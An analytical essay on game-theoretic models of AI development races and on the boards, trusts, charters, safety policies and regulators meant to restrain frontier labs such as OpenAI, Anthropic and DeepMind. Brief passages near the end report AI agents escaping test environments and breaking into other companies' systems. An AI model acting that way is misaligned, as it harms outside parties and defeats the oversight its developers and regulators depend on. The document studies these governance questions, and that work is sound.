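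Their historical cases include the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built quickly. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have given the United States less reason to hurry.

### Sharing the winner's gains

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models what happens if the teams promise that the winner will give part of its gains to good causes.

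Let τ be the share that the winner gives away, and let d be how much the teams dislike the causes that receive it, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The promise multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)

If the winner gives away half and d is 0.2, enmity is multiplied by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. An enmity of 0.5 becomes 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. If the winner gives everything away, enmity falls to zero and the leader can choose complete safety.

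The promise can also benefit the firms, because they are less likely to lose everything in a disaster. In one example with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, both expect to do better by pledging everything if d is at most about 0.4. Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should bind only if every competitor signs. Enforcing it is harder, because the winner of such a race might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

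Some gain-sharing already exists. Google has invested in Anthropic, so Google would profit if Anthropic beat it. The Anthropic founders' charitable pledges could also make rivals mind losing to them a little less, but only if the rivals like the causes the founders choose.

### Does a worse catastrophe make racers more careful?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more care when a disaster would be worse. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing 5 and a disaster 0. Compared with winning, losing is half as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 0.5. If a disaster is instead worth −15, losing is only a fifth as bad, and enmity falls to 0.2. A leader with a lead of 0.1 then raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.5.

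Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, came to the opposite conclusion. Two players can deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It works with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

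The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between them. Leading is better when V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π). This threshold is 1.25 if I is 1, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π, which is 3.75 when D is 10. For any value between 1.25 and 3.75, both players rush to deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D to 20 raises the upper limit to 6.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy recklessly.

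The two models disagree because they give the players different choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams decide how careful to be, and a winner suffers from its own carelessness. In Tan's, players can only go first or second, and the danger is the same either way. The size of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because it assumes that a rival is about to deploy an equally risky system. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the size would matter again. Tan's result is therefore most plausible for the last stage of a race that nobody expects to stop.

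Tan also shows how somebody could race out of principle. If a player believes that its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and leading becomes more attractive by

D × (π of own AGI − π of rival's AGI)

Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. With D at 10, this "saviour premium" is 0.5, and the threshold for deploying falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. With D at 20, the threshold is zero, so the player would deploy an AGI even if it had no commercial value to the player. The founders who fear catastrophe most therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples, though at most one of them can be right that he is more likely to succeed than the other two.

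Sharing the prize also helps here. With D at 10, the follower would have to receive 40% of the AGI's value for the players to wait as long as society would want. A fine on unsafe deployment would work if it were twice the cost of the catastrophe, but Tan admits that nobody could pay it.

### Rivals who slow down

Researchers have also found conditions under which selfish rivals restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge.

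Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of full racing speed. Slowing to that pace would reduce their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so slowing down together is better for them if racing carries more than about a 10% annual risk of disaster. But each may still be tempted to race ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low enough and always hold back when it is high enough. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last, and each firm does what it expects its rival to do.

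Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached a different conclusion because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and can't respond to what they see. Frontier labs release models every few months and react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation.

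Trust plays a similar part in races between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race to build superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they race. The advantage of winning ranges from 0 to 1 and partly reflects hostility. Depending on how much the states fear a catastrophe, both pause, both race, the leader pauses while the other races, or each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. The states can agree to pause at a lower level of fear when the advantage of winning is smaller. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a state that is behind but not very hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

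Personal relations could matter most in the intermediate cases, where the outcome depends on expectations. In those cases, believing that a rival will break a promise is enough to make a chief executive race, even without hatred, and Amodei came to believe this about Altman. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of frontier AI, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh note. That suggests the labs may be in this intermediate range, though expressing support is easy.

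### Experiments with the race game

These models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 participants from the online research platform Prolific behaved when each played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner could also lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

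Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. One reason may be that players could win by taking only a small risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it created only a 10% risk of a setback.

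The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe than if the rival had chosen Safe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. It applied when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete analyses. The researchers did not predict either pattern, so both need a new experiment to confirm them.

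*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did, and that people's choices varied more. This may matter if labs start to rely on AI for strategic advice.

Neither study tests whether enmity makes people less careful. The players in the human experiment were strangers, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A better test would make a disaster harm both players and vary how much the loser minded losing. The experiment is still useful evidence that recklessness can spread between people who have no reason to dislike each other.

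### How well the models fit the labs

Nobody has measured enmity for any lab. Insiders have described plenty of hostility between Altman and Amodei, but harsh remarks don't show how either man would compare the other's success with a disaster. The labs' actions are better evidence. A lab with an enmity of 1 would gain nothing from a rival's success and would have no reason to help it. Yet SpaceX rented Anthropic a data centre, and Altman asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's contract terms to every lab. These choices suggest that enmity is well below 1, at least for the stakes so far.

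OpenAI and Anthropic are both very valuable, so whichever is behind has not lost much yet. That could change if AGI gave one lab a decisive advantage, and their leaders may be racing because they expect it to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the labs may be acting with more enmity than the stakes justify.

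Emery-Xu and colleagues give two sources of enmity, an existing rivalry and the harm that losing would do, so it can arise without dislike. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if the other country building one had been Britain instead of Germany.

Distrust can have the same effect as enmity. Suppose the second team has no enmity toward the leader but believes that the leader's true safety is only half of what it appears to be. If the leader's safety appears to be s, staying behind seems worth 0.5 × s to the second team. With a lead of 0.1, the second team stays behind only if 0.5 × s is at least s − 0.1, so the leader must keep its safety at or below 0.2 to stay ahead, the same limit as with an enmity of 0.5.

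The measures that might help depend on the cause of the rivalry. Outside audits could reduce distrust, and sharing the gains could make losing less harmful, but neither would do much about a grudge. If, as Amodei's supporters say, his wariness of Altman is mostly distrust, good evidence of OpenAI's safety should reduce it.

Most of these models also treat safety purely as a cost, but customers sometimes pay for it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes the chance that customers find out a firm is careless and refuse its product. In each round, two firms share a market worth 4. Taking precautions costs 1, and a careless firm works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If customers never find out, a careless firm earns 2.4 a round and its careful rival 0.6. If they find out half the time, the careless firm earns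 1.2 and the careful one 1.8.

In such a market, a lab with a distrusted rival has a reason to be safer, because it can win customers by earning their trust. Anthropic's "healthy alternative" marketing relies on this. But customers can punish only what they can see, so labs have a strong incentive to prevent failures such as data leaks or agents that break into other companies' systems, and a weak one to take precautions against a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

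## Boards, trusts and promises meant to outlast their founders

A leader who promises that his lab will be careful may later change his mind or lose his job. Several founders have therefore used contracts, charters and special shares to try to bind their labs' owners, their successors or themselves. We learn whether these arrangements work only when someone powerful wants to do what they forbid.

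### DeepMind and Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to two conditions from Hassabis and his co-founders: it would not use their technology for military purposes, and an ethics board would oversee the technology. But the founders could do little if Google ignored either condition, because it now owned the company. DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board.

DeepMind's founders then tried to loosen Google's ownership. They suggested a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, who were badly placed to restrain Google.

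DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet forgave £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have left, but without the computers, the code or the money.

The military condition lasted longer. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, later resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary treats this as a breach of the terms of the 2014 sale. That is a fair reading of the spirit of those terms, but Google has never published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition covered models built a decade later.

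The independence DeepMind kept seems to have depended on Hassabis himself. After he stepped back in August 2026, his successor began reporting directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

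### The promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, made an unusual promise known as the merge-and-assist clause. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In the terms of the race models, a lab that kept this promise would have an enmity of zero towards a rival it trusted.

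The clause was weak because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and safe enough, and no rival could sue to enforce it. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 weakened it further. Amodei's notes from the time, described in Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, show that protecting the clause was his main safety demand in the deal. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

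Amodei now competes with OpenAI, but his account of Microsoft's veto is plausible. An investor that had just bought a share of OpenAI's future profits was unlikely to let the company give its staff and computers to someone else, and any other investor of that size would probably have asked for the same protection. The cost of computing therefore explains the veto better than Altman's character does. His character matters more to whether he was honest with Amodei about it.

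OpenAI has never announced that the clause applies. Several lab leaders have predicted AGI within a few years, so someone could argue that the clause's timing condition has been met, but OpenAI would also have to concede that a competitor was ahead and deserved its help. Insiders told the *New Yorker* that the charter no longer guides the company.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had the strongest formal powers of any of these arrangements. It controlled the company, owed its duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat or vote. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

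At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. Their announcement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

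On Saturday 18 November, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. An executive told staff that the board had not dismissed him over misconduct or safety practices, which made the board's silence about its reasons more damaging. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its leaders in charge, the closest OpenAI has come to joining a safer rival. Sutskever later testified that the discussions ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

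On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to the office on a guest pass to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati wanted Altman back, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab.

On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

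Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman gave up his seat for the time being and accepted an investigation.

The directors never lost their legal power. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three outvoted him and could have refused to resign. But they would have been left with a company that had hardly any staff and ran on Microsoft's computers, while Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models. The employees and Microsoft together held the actual power because they could rebuild the lab elsewhere without the board.

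The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had stayed away. The letter therefore reflected both loyalty and self-interest. In Klepper and Thompson's model of spin-offs, people leave when living with a disagreement would be worse for them than starting again. Microsoft's offer removed almost all the burden of starting again for 700 people.

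The board weakened its own position. It had no permanent successor ready, had not prepared Microsoft, and withheld Sutskever's long memo of complaints about Altman. If it had published its evidence on the Friday it fired Altman, it might have split the staff. Altman's popularity also mattered, because a chief executive the staff disliked could not have used Microsoft's offer in the same way. But Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's researchers whoever led them, so better preparation by the board might not have been enough.

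The new directors hired a law firm, which concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. The investigation produced no written report, so outsiders still cannot compare its conclusion with the evidence.

### What OpenAI's foundation can still do

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had to be satisfied that the non-profit was not giving away its assets. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

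OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its safety and security committee can block a model's release. Under terms agreed with Delaware, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

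The last term matters because the law treats non-profits and public benefit corporations differently. As the blogger jeanne-s points out, a non-profit board can turn down money without shareholders suing it. The board of a public benefit corporation has to consider the public benefit but need not put it first. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue such a board for balancing profit and public benefit badly, and they seldom object to high profits.

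On paper, the foundation can do what the old board did in 2023. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so to remove the company's directors they would have had to remove most of themselves. The staff and Microsoft also keep much of the leverage they had in 2023. The foundation is not known to have used its powers against Altman.

The attorneys general did better than either the board or Musk. Unlike Musk, they had standing to act on the charity's behalf, and OpenAI could neither dismiss them nor hire them away. OpenAI also needed their agreement quickly, because SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made billions of dollars of its investment depend on the restructuring. But OpenAI gave up less than it appeared to, given how much the two boards overlapped.

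### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted its management, and in 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on their own management. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock, Class T, whose only purpose is to elect directors. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

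By 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from early October, loops (2026) found that one of the four was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. That left three directors from the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, so he would have decided any tied vote. The trust therefore has a working majority only when it fills all its seats and its directors agree.

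The trustees elect their own successors, which protects them from the founders, but they are less protected from shareholders. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a Harvard Law paper's warning about this weakness. loops noted that the trust agreement was not public as of early October.

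Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to allow a public share sale, describes a second device, a single Class F share that belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. It gives no right to profits, and issuing new shares can't dilute it.

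The founders' votes are far out of proportion to their stake in the company. The seven own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or about 1.68 billion together. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its public benefit fund, which implies that it has around 16.9 billion shares in total and that the founders own about 10% of them.

1.68 ÷ 16.9 ≈ 10%

If Anthropic's founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. This is a strong form of founder control, meaning founders' power to decide a company's course against the wishes of its other owners.

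The Class F share constrains public shareholders but not the founders. It protects Anthropic's mission from an investor who wants to cut safety spending, and it may stop outside investors from assembling the majority needed to change the trust. It offers no protection if the founders change their minds, and they could be a large part of any majority against the trustees.

Control of Anthropic also depends on seven particular founders: the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was still fair to call Mann a co-founder. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to cast the votes, and if they can't agree, the votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. If four of the seven left, two of the last three could direct 50.1%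 of the vote. The founders' share lapses once there have been fewer than three of them for 90 days.

The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust is the only part of the structure meant to outlast the founders. In October its trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security analyst Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put the arrangement under increasing pressure.

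Accounts of the trustees' power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be right, because Anthropic's safety framework gives the trustees a veto in one narrow situation.

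### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would have matching safeguards in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

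Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold; governments had moved slowly, and Washington had come to care more about competitiveness than safety; and one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. On the last point, Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest security standard "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

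Uncertain tests are the weakest of these reasons, because Anthropic had already found a way to deal with them. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, so it adopted the stricter safeguards, and by its own account the cost was reasonable. A much stronger reason is that the later safeguards were impossible, so a company that kept the old promise might have had to stop for years and wait for governments that were not planning to act.

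Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter, telling *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported the remark. The argument assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. In Tan's model, where each player trusts itself more than the other, the same reasoning makes the most fearful founder race hardest.

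Anthropic probably had a commercial motive as well. It filed confidentially for its share sale a little over three months later, and an open-ended promise to stop work would have been hard to explain to investors.

Part of the promise remains. Anthropic will delay development if it has a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if its competitors all have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races predicts the most carelessness.

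Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals. It grades its own progress and issues risk reports every three to six months, each approved by the chief executive and a designated safety officer. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals impose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve, which gives the trustees a veto. But the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust, so a majority of directors could remove that veto. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

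GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that other parts of the framework, such as the safety officer, have been there since the first version. The company had always called the policy a living document, so it broke no rule by changing it. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders still felt the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's commitments were worth much.

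The criticism grew as the share sale approached. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the abandoned pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

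The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so their number is better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic than of what they want it to do. The statement is consistent with Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, since the highest grade was a C+.

Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its 2023 promise, because it withdrew the promise before it required a pause. Later that year Anthropic froze some of its training after accidents, and OpenAI paused twice, though neither had unconditionally promised to do so. Accidents that outsiders could see influenced both companies more than their written commitments had.

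### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also restrain a leader, as OpenAI's staff did over Brockman's political donations, but only if they can object without losing their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was the Hugging Face hack in July. OpenAI then asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

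OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, which CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reproduces in part, the company said it had parted ways with them the week before. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had shared.

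The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

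Both accounts could be partly true. A company that has just had a security breach has good reason to be strict about confidential information, and a researcher who works with an outside investigator has to share some. Neither side has published the messages, which would show whether the three shared more than their colleagues understood to be allowed. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar disclosures to a customer or supplier.

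The firings' effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they sent their letter to OpenAI's safety and security committee and two other advisory groups. Those bodies should hear such complaints, but the company gave the public reply and stood by its decision.

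Until spring 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it or lose their vested shares. It dropped the practice after the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, so the three researchers could at least publish their side. California's SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to their managers, but not those who report them to an outside evaluator such as METR.

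### Regulators, institutes and outside evaluators

A public body keeps its powers when a founder changes his mind. The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest such powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, about 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

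The Commission has not yet used these powers to impose a penalty. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which could leave the Commission able to inspect finished products but not the tests in which these accidents happened.

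European law can also change as politics changes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. It left the rules for frontier models in force, but governments could delay those too if they came to see them as a burden on European companies.

The government institutes that test AI have less power. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to demand a model and relies on the labs' agreement. The American institute began under President Biden in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute survived although Trump opposed much of Biden's AI policy, but it puts more emphasis on security and American competitiveness, and its budget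 is far below what outside analysts think it needs.

METR and similar groups depend even more on the labs' cooperation. METR could investigate the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI invited it in. In their letter, the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. A lab that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the group again. Anthropic's new policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company but doesn't mention reviewers whose donors have one. That gap could matter because a few funders with stakes in Anthropic pay for much of the field.

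### How the devices have held up

| Device | Whom it binds | Test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's conditions of sale | Google's leaders | DeepMind's bid for independence, to 2021; military demand for Google's models | Google kept control and accepted military work |
| OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause | OpenAI's leaders | Microsoft's investment, 2019 | Microsoft reportedly gained a veto; OpenAI has never invoked the clause |
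| OpenAI's non-profit board | Altman | Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Altman returned in five days and three directors left |
| State supervision of charities | OpenAI's leaders | Plan to end the non-profit's control, 2024–25 | The non-profit kept control |
| OpenAI Foundation's powers | OpenAI's directors and managers | None known | – |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's founders and other directors | Consultation on dropping the pause, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the pause |
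| Anthropic's Class F share | Public shareholders | None yet | – |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Anthropic's leaders | Pressure from competitors | Anthropic withdrew it before it required a pause |
| Dissent by OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI's managers | Dispute over contact with METR, 2026 | Three researchers lost their jobs; the reason is in dispute |
| EU AI Act | Labs that sell in Europe | Investigations reportedly due from December 2026 | Too early to tell |
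| US testing institute | Labs that cooperate with it | Change of president, 2025 | Survived with a new name and emphasis |
| METR's investigation | OpenAI | Hugging Face hack, 2026 | METR published its report |

In five of these cases a device stood directly in the way of something a company's leaders or owners wanted: DeepMind's conditions, the merge-and-assist clause, the non-profit board, the supervision of charities and the pause commitment. Only the supervision of charities clearly prevailed. Five cases are too few to estimate how often such devices work. If they worked half the time, and each case were independent, one success or none in five would still happen about 19% of the time:

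(1 + 5) ÷ 2⁵ = 6 ÷ 32 ≈ 19%

The cases are not independent either, since three of the five concern OpenAI.

The arrangements that survived gave power to people outside the company, and its leaders could neither dismiss them nor rewrite the rules. This was true of the attorneys general, the American institute and METR. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, could propose changes to their own pause commitment, and OpenAI's staff could bring down its board. The outside bodies also asked for fairly little. METR wanted to publish a report, and the attorneys general wanted a non-profit to keep control of a company that could go on growing. No outside body has yet tried to make a frontier lab give up a model it wanted to keep selling.
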